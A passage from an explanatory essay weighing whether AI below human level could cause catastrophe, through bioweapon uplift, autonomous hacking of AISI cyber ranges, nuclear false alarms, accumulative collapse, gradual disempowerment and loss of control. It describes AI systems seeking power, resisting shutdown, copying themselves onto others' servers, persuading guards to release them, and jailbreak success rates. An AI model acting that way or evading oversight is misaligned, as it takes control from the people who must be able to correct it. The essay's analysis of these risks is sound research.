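By the original count, 56 people with AI had chosen correctly, and only 12 of them, about 21%, then succeeded at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%. The others might have succeeded less often even with the right materials and method, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger benefit.

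Other laboratory trials are too small to settle the matter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares several studies, reports that the pilot had ten participants and that its results leaned in favour of AI. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The same paper lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants that found no evidence of a benefit.

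AI helps beginners much more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks and questions. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through reconstructing a known virus, though the Active Site participants often failed to turn accurate guidance into results.

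Even the newest models struggle with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. A different choice might sometimes have been just as good, so the score probably understates the agents' judgement. The agents also did better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

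Some newer trials compare AI models only with each other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the AI company Reflection compared its model Beam with an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3, as an aid to planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Participants did no laboratory work, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Every participant used AI, so the trial can't show how much danger the models add compared with working without AI.

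### Why one strong link may not be enough

Suppose an attack has five steps: choosing a method, getting the materials, making the weapon, delivering it and avoiding arrest until it is done. If each step has a 50% chance of succeeding and all five have to succeed, the attack has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of success. An AI system that raises the chance of one step succeeding to 90% raises the overall chance to just under 6%. Raising all five steps to 90% would raise it to 59%.

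According to the bottleneck objection to the single-skill argument, someone with expert help on one step still has to get through four others, so the attack will probably fail. Making success likely would take help with nearly every step, which is closer to what a general-purpose system offers.

The same arithmetic can support the single-skill argument. Going from 3% to nearly 6% almost doubles the chance of success. If 100 groups tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from about three to between five and six, a large increase when each attack could kill thousands. AI might also persuade more groups to try. The result depends, too, on assuming that all five steps are equally hard. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds only 1% of the time, the overall chance is about 0.7%. Improving the one skill needed for that step so that it also succeeds 90% of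 the time raises the overall chance to 59%, about 90 times higher.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether an attack has one bottleneck or several. Aum's experience and the Active Site trial both suggest that there are several for weapons that someone has to make and handle. Forecasters seem to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory, an outbreak caused by people would be only twice as likely. The second number may be smaller partly because people who need no help from AI can also cause such outbreaks. These are opinions about events with very little history, but the gap is what one would expect if laboratory skill were only one of several obstacles.

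Treating an attack as five independent steps is also a simplification. Real attackers can retry a failed step, unless the failure uses up their money or alerts the police. An early mistake can make every later step harder.

### Breaking into computer networks

Cyberattacks involve far less physical work, so an AI system can attempt a whole attack itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that simulated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December these two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range in every completed run.

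Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI designed its defences with outside specialists and included no deliberate weaknesses. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

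AISI's task was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security staff watched for intruders or responded to them, and one of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most companies today. A mistake in its setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones. But AISI thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The single-skill argument depends on how much the models would help a human attacker, which AISI didn't measure.

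Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

Members of the public also face safeguards that AISI's test left out. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success if each had an independent 8.5% chance, but real attempts aren't independent, since some tricks always fail and others keep working. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so someone who keeps trying may lose access.

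Past cyberattacks have caused much more disruption than death. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate, but no known mass casualties. A long power cut in winter or the failure of many hospitals at once could kill large numbers of people. To cause either, an attacker would have to break in and then overcome backup systems and repair crews, and defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix weaknesses first. There is strong evidence that AI can now do the skilled part of a serious cyberattack, but mass death from such an attack is still hypothetical.

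### False alarms near nuclear weapons

In the military case, the weapon already exists, so no one has to build it or learn to use it. The danger is that an AI system gives bad information to the people who control the weapon, or decides for them whether to use it.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

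The system's only skill was detecting launches, and in this case it performed badly. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have recognised the mistake without him, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to starting a war. The incident still shows that a very limited machine can bring people nearer to a catastrophe. Unlike in the single-skill argument about terrorists, the danger here came from the machine's error.

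In a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI in autonomous nuclear systems could accidentally kill millions of people, and that flawed systems of limited intelligence are more likely to do so than superintelligent ones. They give no probabilities. Their claim is convincing if both systems have the same authority, because the one that mistakes clouds for missiles more often will raise more false alarms.

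But people are less likely to question a machine that has been reliable. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were new. An officer whose AI system had been right for twenty years might not have doubted it, because of automation bias. A system that makes fewer errors can therefore be more dangerous if people catch a smaller share of them, as in the example of the clerks replaced by software.

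A narrow but highly skilled system could also be dangerous when it works as intended. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, pointed out in 2018 that AI might become good at tracking mobile missile launchers and submarines. A country that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might then prepare to launch them sooner, which would leave it less time to discover a false alarm.

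In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This makes a fully automatic launch less likely, but a person could still act on a machine's mistake, which is the danger Petrov faced.

### Safety thresholds and the models that cross them

AI companies' safety rules reflect the single-skill argument. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which safeguards a model needs, has separate ratings for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity and for the ability to improve AI itself. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Although OpenAI announced an "AGI era" at the same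 launch, the definition does not mention general intelligence, so a program that could do this and nothing else would get the same rating.

Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. The company said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a trial of bioweapon planning, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*. People with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the stricter safeguards, scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's decision was a precaution and doesn't prove that Opus 4 could have helped anyone carry out an attack.

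Although the thresholds concern particular skills, the models that have crossed them are all highly capable general-purpose systems. Harm from one of these models would therefore be poor evidence that weak AI is enough to cause harm. On Zero Energy, the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely, rather than causing slightly less damage than its successors. Hacking a protected network seems to depend on planning, testing ideas and recovering from mistakes, which are useful in almost any difficult work. Nobody has shown that a narrow system could hack such a network without these abilities.

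Biology has many narrow AI tools, including programs that design proteins, but until recently they were hard for non-specialists to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general-purpose agents can now carry out some of these design workflows themselves, which could let more people use the tools and let experts test far more designs. In 2022, the program that proposed VX needed a team of drug researchers to run it. If an agent can run such a program, the program is still as dangerous as before in an expert's hands, but how many other people can use it depends on the agent's general ability.

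## Could many smaller AI harms add up to a catastrophe?

A cyberattack, a wave of job losses or a bitter election would have to be far worse than any so far to ruin a civilisation on its own. But a society that suffers several at once may handle all of them badly and have little capacity left to deal with a war or a pandemic. Some researchers argue that AI could cause a catastrophe this way, even if no single system were powerful enough to cause one alone. These researchers assume very different levels of AI ability, and most say little about how people would try to limit the harm.

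### AI as a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord distinguished the sources of existential risk, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, from existential risk factors. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, but doesn't destroy humanity's prospects by itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population and humanity recovered, but another such war could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to invent worse ones.

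Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied this idea to AI that already existed. Their diagram traces paths from the effects of AI to recognised sources of existential risk. One path leads through relations between states to nuclear war. Governments come to believe that AI will determine which countries are rich and well armed. Each fears that its rivals will get ahead, so it spends more on military AI, takes fewer precautions and cooperates less on other problems. AI also changes what spies and hackers can do, which makes governments more suspicious of each other. If the rivalry becomes a military confrontation between nuclear powers, a first strike becomes more likely. Smoke from burning cities could then block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter.

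The evidence is weaker for the later steps on this path. Countries already compete over AI. Since October 2022, for example, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing their military uses. But the two countries had other reasons to distrust each other, and they have sometimes agreed about AI, as when Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. An arms race also doesn't have to end in war. The United States and the Soviet Union kept one up for four decades without fighting each other directly. The evidence for the last step comes from climate models, since no one has fought a full-scale nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after such a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Billions would still be alive, so it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never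 recovered.

*Great power conflict*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess of between 0.05% and 2% for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. If tension over AI raised that chance by a tenth, it would add between 0.005 and 0.2 percentage points. Even the lower figure would be worth worrying about, because everyone's future is at stake. But the tenth is a made-up number, since nobody has measured how much AI adds to the chance of war.

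In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they consider. They therefore recommend it as a subject for research, but they call comparisons based on the diagram "speculative at best". They also mostly set aside the ways AI might reduce existential risk.

This path doesn't depend on AI having any particular ability, so it fits the claim that systems below human level can contribute to the worst outcomes. However, much of the rivalry comes from what governments expect AI to become. A government that thought AI would never get past chatbots and image recognition would have less reason to race. Expecting human-level AI may therefore add to this danger before anyone has built it.

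### Collapse by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller AI harms might combine into a catastrophe. Most earlier writing focused on what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, ends humanity or its prospects. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to absorb damage, correct errors and recover, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

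Kasirzadeh takes four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. Something disturbs the system, the disturbance spreads through a network, feedback amplifies it, and at some threshold the whole system abruptly changes state, as a glass shatters under growing pressure. An interruption can stop this cascade before the fourth stage. The flash crash of 2010 went through the first three stages in minutes, until a brief halt in trading broke the feedback loop.

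Kasirzadeh illustrates how the fourth stage might come about with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER" after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation have left too little trust to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation breaks down.

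Kasirzadeh offers this scenario as a thought experiment. It makes the hypothesis concrete, but several parts of it go far beyond anything researchers have observed. The payroll data show less hiring of young people in some occupations, which is far less severe than the scenario's loss of 40% of jobs. In the experiments on social media feeds, algorithms increased political hostility only slightly.

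The AI in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is also quite capable. AI systems do their own maintenance and even their own creative development, so new jobs never appear in large numbers. Laboratories with minimal expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. This "perfect storm" doesn't require superintelligence, but it may well require something close to human-level AI. Kasirzadeh holds that the core argument works for either general or narrower systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps routes to several kinds of disaster, likewise lists the competence required for gradual loss of control as "variable". Neither work establishes the minimum level of capability at which AI could cause these outcomes.

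Societies have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that today's world is so closely connected that a failure in one region can become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic supports the claim about spread, but it is poor evidence of irreversible collapse because the same connections helped people recover. Scientists published the virus's genome within weeks, the first vaccines arrived within a year, and world output, which fell by about 3% in 2020, passed its earlier level in 2021.

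*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm; these harms will interact, doing much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone; and the combined damage will cause an existential catastrophe or amount to one. As an example of harms interacting, a cyberattack on hospitals would kill more people during an epidemic. But some interactions could reduce harm. People who have learned to distrust what they see online may be harder to reach with propaganda, as well as with the truth.

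Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, as NASA studies how a space mission might fail. Bales sets aside AI's benefits, such as better defences against hacking. That makes sense for this purpose, but an estimate of the catastrophe's likelihood would have to include them. Bales also assumes that AI will equal or exceed human performance at many tasks, so this version of the argument doesn't rely on weak AI either.

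### Losing influence a little at a time

A society could keep its electricity and economic growth and still suffer an existential catastrophe if people permanently lost the power to shape their future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a war, a collapse or a plot by AI systems. They start from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People visibly influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but the less visible influence they have from being needed as workers, taxpayers or soldiers may matter more.

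In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and payments for labour about 60%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. If AI does that work more cheaply, less money reaches workers and companies have less reason to serve them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' prosperity, and one with automated police doesn't have to worry that they will refuse an order. Harmful ideologies have also had a limit, because one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but that limit wouldn't apply to an ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves.

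Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably while controlling an ever smaller share of resources and decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the comfortable outcome an enormous loss of human potential. Whether that outcome deserves the same label as extinction depends on how much one values control over the future relative to welfare.

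*Gradual Disempowerment* is a better argument that AI could do existential harm slowly than that AI below human level could do it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden leap in AI, but it does assume that AI will eventually compete with or outperform people across nearly all cognitive work. They point out that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left people free to move to others. In one of their graphs, based on economic simulations, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the factory example, too, automation could create jobs only until a machine did both tasks.

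Parts of the mechanism may still work with simpler technology. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so can more easily ignore their citizens. Oil would have this effect without any intelligence, but political scientists disagree about how much it damages democracy. Michael Ross found that oil wealth makes democracy less likely, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over long periods, found no such effect. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic.

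Even the most autocratic oil state has needed people to police it, but narrow AI can reduce that need. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is direct evidence that a system with one limited skill can weaken people's ability to resist. China already had many other means of control, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere.

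*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a loss of influence on a much smaller scale, in real conversations with chatbots. A person might come away with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. Merely deferring to a chatbot doesn't count, since taking good advice can be sensible. Competition could turn this personal problem into an economic one and so connect it to Kulveit's scenario. If teams of people and chatbots produce work that reflects human values badly but costs less, they could displace people who work alone. This connection is still a hypothesis.

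### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the damage worse but leave out negative feedback, which counteracts change. In both accounts, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, which Jedlička finds historically implausible. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

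Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, while China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. For disempowerment to be global and permanent, very different political systems would all have to fail to prevent it.

The social upheaval in Jedlička's title comes from the expectation of superhuman AI, possibly long before the technology exists. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may stop or redirect its development, which could prevent the takeover. Expectations can also make the predicted outcome more likely, as in the arms race that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, where fear of falling behind makes governments less cautious.

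These scenarios include some resistance, so the charge that they omit it all is a little too strong. In Kasirzadeh's graph, the accumulative path zigzags to show possible local recoveries. But the overall trend is still towards fragility, and Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why the recoveries would always be too small. More than a year before Jedlička's critique, Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and gave reasons why they might fail. Companies can spend their profits from AI on lobbying and persuasion. Solving a problem in one area can also create one in another. For example, if a government supports everyone who has lost work to AI, it gains economic power over people whose taxes it no longer needs.

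*Memetic Capture* (2026), also written before the critique, gives another reason to doubt that resistance would start. Workers can tell when they have lost their jobs, but people whose values have shifted under the influence of AI may not feel that they have lost anything, because culture shapes what people want. This idea is hard to test, since contented people might have lost something they can't perceive or might have nothing to complain about. The screenwriters' strike shows that at least some people do notice when AI changes how culture is made.

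People may also resist a harm without repairing it. The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines, did not stop mechanization. Jedlička acknowledges that a government may suppress an uprising and come out stronger. A violent conflict over AI could also cause much of the damage that Kasirzadeh fears. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected their mistakes in time, but those that did are the ones that survive as examples, so their record may make recovery look easier than it is. The critique gives good reason to expect a less smooth path than the gradual scenarios describe, but much less reason to expect a good outcome.

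### A model of damage and repair

We can make the disagreement more precise with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a healthy society has a resilience of 100 and collapses if its resilience falls below 60. Every year, AI removes 6 points, and society repairs a fraction k of the gap between its resilience and 100. If resilience is R this year, it will be R − 6 + k(100 − R) next year. The numbers are invented, and nobody measures resilience on such a scale.

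With k = 0.2, resilience falls to 94 in the first year. In the second, it loses another 6 points but regains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, leaving 89.2. Repair grows with the shortfall. At a resilience of 70, society regains 0.2 × 30 = 6 points a year, which equals the loss, so the decline stops. With k = 0.1, repair would not balance the damage until resilience had fallen to 40, and resilience would drop below 60 in the eleventh year. The dividing line is k = 0.15, where repair balances the damage at a resilience of 60.

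The two societies look almost the same at first. After three years, the society with faster repair stands at 85.4 and the other at 83.7. A survey with a margin of error of two points could not reliably distinguish them, although one is heading for a weakened but stable condition and the other for collapse. A few years without a crisis would therefore be weak evidence of which society people were living in.

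The repair rate may change as the damage grows. The table also includes two such cases, and one in which AI does more damage every year.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| k stays at 0.2 | Settles at 70 |
| k stays at 0.1 | Falls below 60 in year 11 |
| k rises from 0.1 to 0.2 once resilience is below 70 | Settles at 70 |
| k falls from 0.2 to 0.1 once resilience is below 80 | Falls below 60 in year 12 |
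| k stays at 0.2, but yearly damage grows by 5% | Falls below 60 in year 12 |

Jedlička expects something like the third row, where harm provokes people into action, though with far more upheaval along the way. Kasirzadeh expects something like the fourth, because accumulated damage leaves a system less able to correct itself. Both could be right about different societies, or about the same society at different times. The last row matters because AI keeps improving, and a repair rate that is good enough for today's systems may be too slow for later ones unless better safeguards limit the damage.

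A society that settles at 70 is still vulnerable to other shocks. If a war or pandemic lowers a society's score by 15 points, a healthy society drops to 85 and recovers, but one that AI has already weakened drops to 55 and collapses. AI is then a risk factor in Ord's sense, because the damage it does would not have caused a collapse without the other shock.

Real repair is more complicated than a single fraction. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) models one institution in which some members join in harmful behaviour once enough of their colleagues have, and works out how to stop the spread at the lowest cost. When a member is exactly at the point of giving in, any strengthening would be enough, but a slighter one would always cost less, so no cheapest repair exists. The designers therefore have to choose a safety margin and accept the added cost. The paper shows that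 researchers can include repair in a formal model, but it doesn't provide a repair rate for a real society, and no one has measured one.

### Which links have evidence?

Whether small AI harms add up depends on whether each one lasts until the next arrives. In the British persuasion experiments, the effect of a conversation with AI had mostly faded within months. The algorithmic feed on X had a more lasting effect, through the accounts it led people to follow. But the experiments on feeds ran for months at most, too short a time to show whether such effects add up. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm from chatbots could build up through repeated daily use, but presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence.

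Institutions recover at very different speeds. Share prices mostly recovered from the flash crash the same afternoon, while some victims of Robodebt are still waiting for compensation years after the scheme ended. Averaging such cases would not show how quickly a whole civilisation would recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that applying lessons from local incidents and recovery exercises to larger disasters requires further assumptions about which resources survive, which systems depend on each other and whether anyone can restore them. Robodebt's victims, for example, had working courts, a free press and a solvent government, none of which the scheme had damaged.

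The first link in the accumulative chain, that AI systems cause separate harms, has the best support. The second, that failures spread through connected systems, also has good evidence, though much of it doesn't involve AI. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Almost all the computers were working again within about ten days, which shows that widespread failures can also be repaired quickly.

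Evidence is weaker for the next step, that harms in different areas amplify each other. Myanmar is probably the closest case, but no one has measured how much Facebook contributed to the violence there. There is some evidence that AI can make a society less able to correct its problems. The Chinese study found that AI weakened protest, and automation bias has a similar effect on a small scale whenever it leads a reviewer to let an error through.

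The threshold is conjecture. Lakes and other ecosystems can change abruptly, but nobody knows whether a whole society has a similar tipping point, or where it would be. Kasirzadeh leaves measuring thresholds to later work and calls for computer simulations of the accumulative hypothesis. Simulations could show which assumptions lead to collapse, as the small model does, but researchers would still have to find out which assumptions are true.

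Permanent collapse has the least support. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, and European societies survived it. No previous disaster involved AI, so this record can't rule out a worse result, but it suggests that even after enormous losses, enough usually remains for people to rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes a failure to recover by some date from a failure ever to recover, and only the second is existential. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that accumulated harms would be existential. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the result is catastrophic but not existential. That version only requires damage to outpace repair for long enough to cause mass death or leave whole societies worse off for generations.

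## Does losing control of AI require human-level intelligence?

A society can repair the damage AI does only while it can still stop or correct the systems responsible. Researchers use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This differs from misuse, where a person directs the system, and from gradual disempowerment, which is slower. Many people who accept that weak AI can do serious harm still think losing control would take a far more capable system, because an ordinary machine does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off.

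### Why a weak system should be easy to stop

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts accidents such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns with AI that seeks power because power would help it reach its goals. Such a system would try to undermine any attempt to stop it, while nothing works against the people who clean up after an accident. A system that doesn't seek power may do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't defend that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential.

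An AI system needs several abilities at once to resist human control. Suppose a program is very good at hacking but understands little else. It copies itself to another company's servers and runs up a large computing bill, and an accountant asks what the charge is for. To avoid discovery, the program would have had to foresee the bill, know that someone would read it, and find a way to pay or explain it. People trying to stop a system can look for whatever it does badly, so its weakest ability may matter more than its strongest.

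*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) states the threshold view that an AI system might need a deep understanding of many subjects to be a major source of existential risk. Such understanding lets people carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies. A system that wanted to develop and use advanced nanotechnology, for example, might have to understand scientific papers, run experiments and predict how people would react. McAleese judged that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, fell well short of this. The nanotechnology example covers only takeovers that depend on a new invention, which may be why McAleese wrote "might".

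The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer list of useful abilities in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. But a system could use one of these skills to gain others. A system that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. A participant in the group's discussion suggested that a master manipulator could instead get human AI researchers to help. On this account, a system could start with one narrow skill but would be broadly capable by the time it took over.

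Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, one of the book's online supplements, they say their argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people.

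They also warn that small improvements can have sudden effects. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has no extra module for engineering, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Their other example is nuclear fission, where the result depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has about 7 after 500 rounds if the average is 0.99, and about 145,000 if it is 1.01.

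Nobody knows whether AI has such a threshold or how near it is, so Yudkowsky and Soares advise against waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they say that AI development could get out of control once AI can automate all AI research, perhaps inside a laboratory and without public warning. Although their book is about superhuman AI, they expect this particular ability to matter first.

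### Would human-level intelligence be enough?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that even a machine as intelligent as a person might be far too weak to escape human control. People are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and build on them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. Grace concludes that we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society.

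People will also have AI tools. If a rogue system is good at hacking, defenders can use similar software to find it. Grace adds that a machine's power would depend on what society allows it to do, such as own property, sign contracts or hold a job.

However, developers can run many copies of one model, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with each other. A hundred thousand copies of a model that could do a physicist's work would be a formidable research organisation, though it would still need someone to build factories. "Human-level" describes a single mind, but control depends on the balance of power between all the AI systems working together and all the people, with their tools, who might oppose them. A very large number of less capable systems could therefore conceivably take control even if one system smarter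 than any person could not.

### Defining dangerous AI by its effects

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define a dangerous system by what it does rather than by how intelligent it is. They call AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. The AI can be one program or many programs that interact.

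Prepotent AI could kill people without aiming to. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Critch and Krueger argue that most large changes to the planet would eventually remove something people need to live if the changes continued.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" suggests several abilities that might make AI prepotent. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research and engineering. A system with this ability would be powerful, but it would not have to match people at nearly every task. It could still be worse than a child at counting mugs in a picture.

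Another is social skill great enough to make nations give up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger point out that one person's speech and writing did much to bring about the Holocaust. That person, Adolf Hitler, did not have superhuman powers of persuasion. But he also had a party, an army and millions of willing followers, and other countries eventually defeated him.

In a 2002 experiment described in The Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Yudkowsky had volunteers guard an imaginary AI in a box while a person played the AI over online chat. The guards knew the AI was supposed to be dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them, yet at least two let it out within two hours. Human-level persuasion was evidently enough for those two. But they were playing a game, and someone who released a real AI might still be able to call for help.

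Defining AI by its effects avoids assuming that only human-level AI could be this dangerous, but it doesn't show that a less capable system could be. Critch and Krueger say only that this is conceivable, and they judged that the AI in use in 2020 posed no existential risk.

### What evolution gives a virus

Critch and Krueger's other route is fast replication, which comes closest to a catastrophe that requires no intelligence. A virus takes a host's cells apart to make copies of itself and can kill the host as a side effect. It only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which doesn't require being more intelligent than the host in any general sense. AI systems that copied themselves and used up the Earth's resources faster than people could react might destroy humanity in a similar way.

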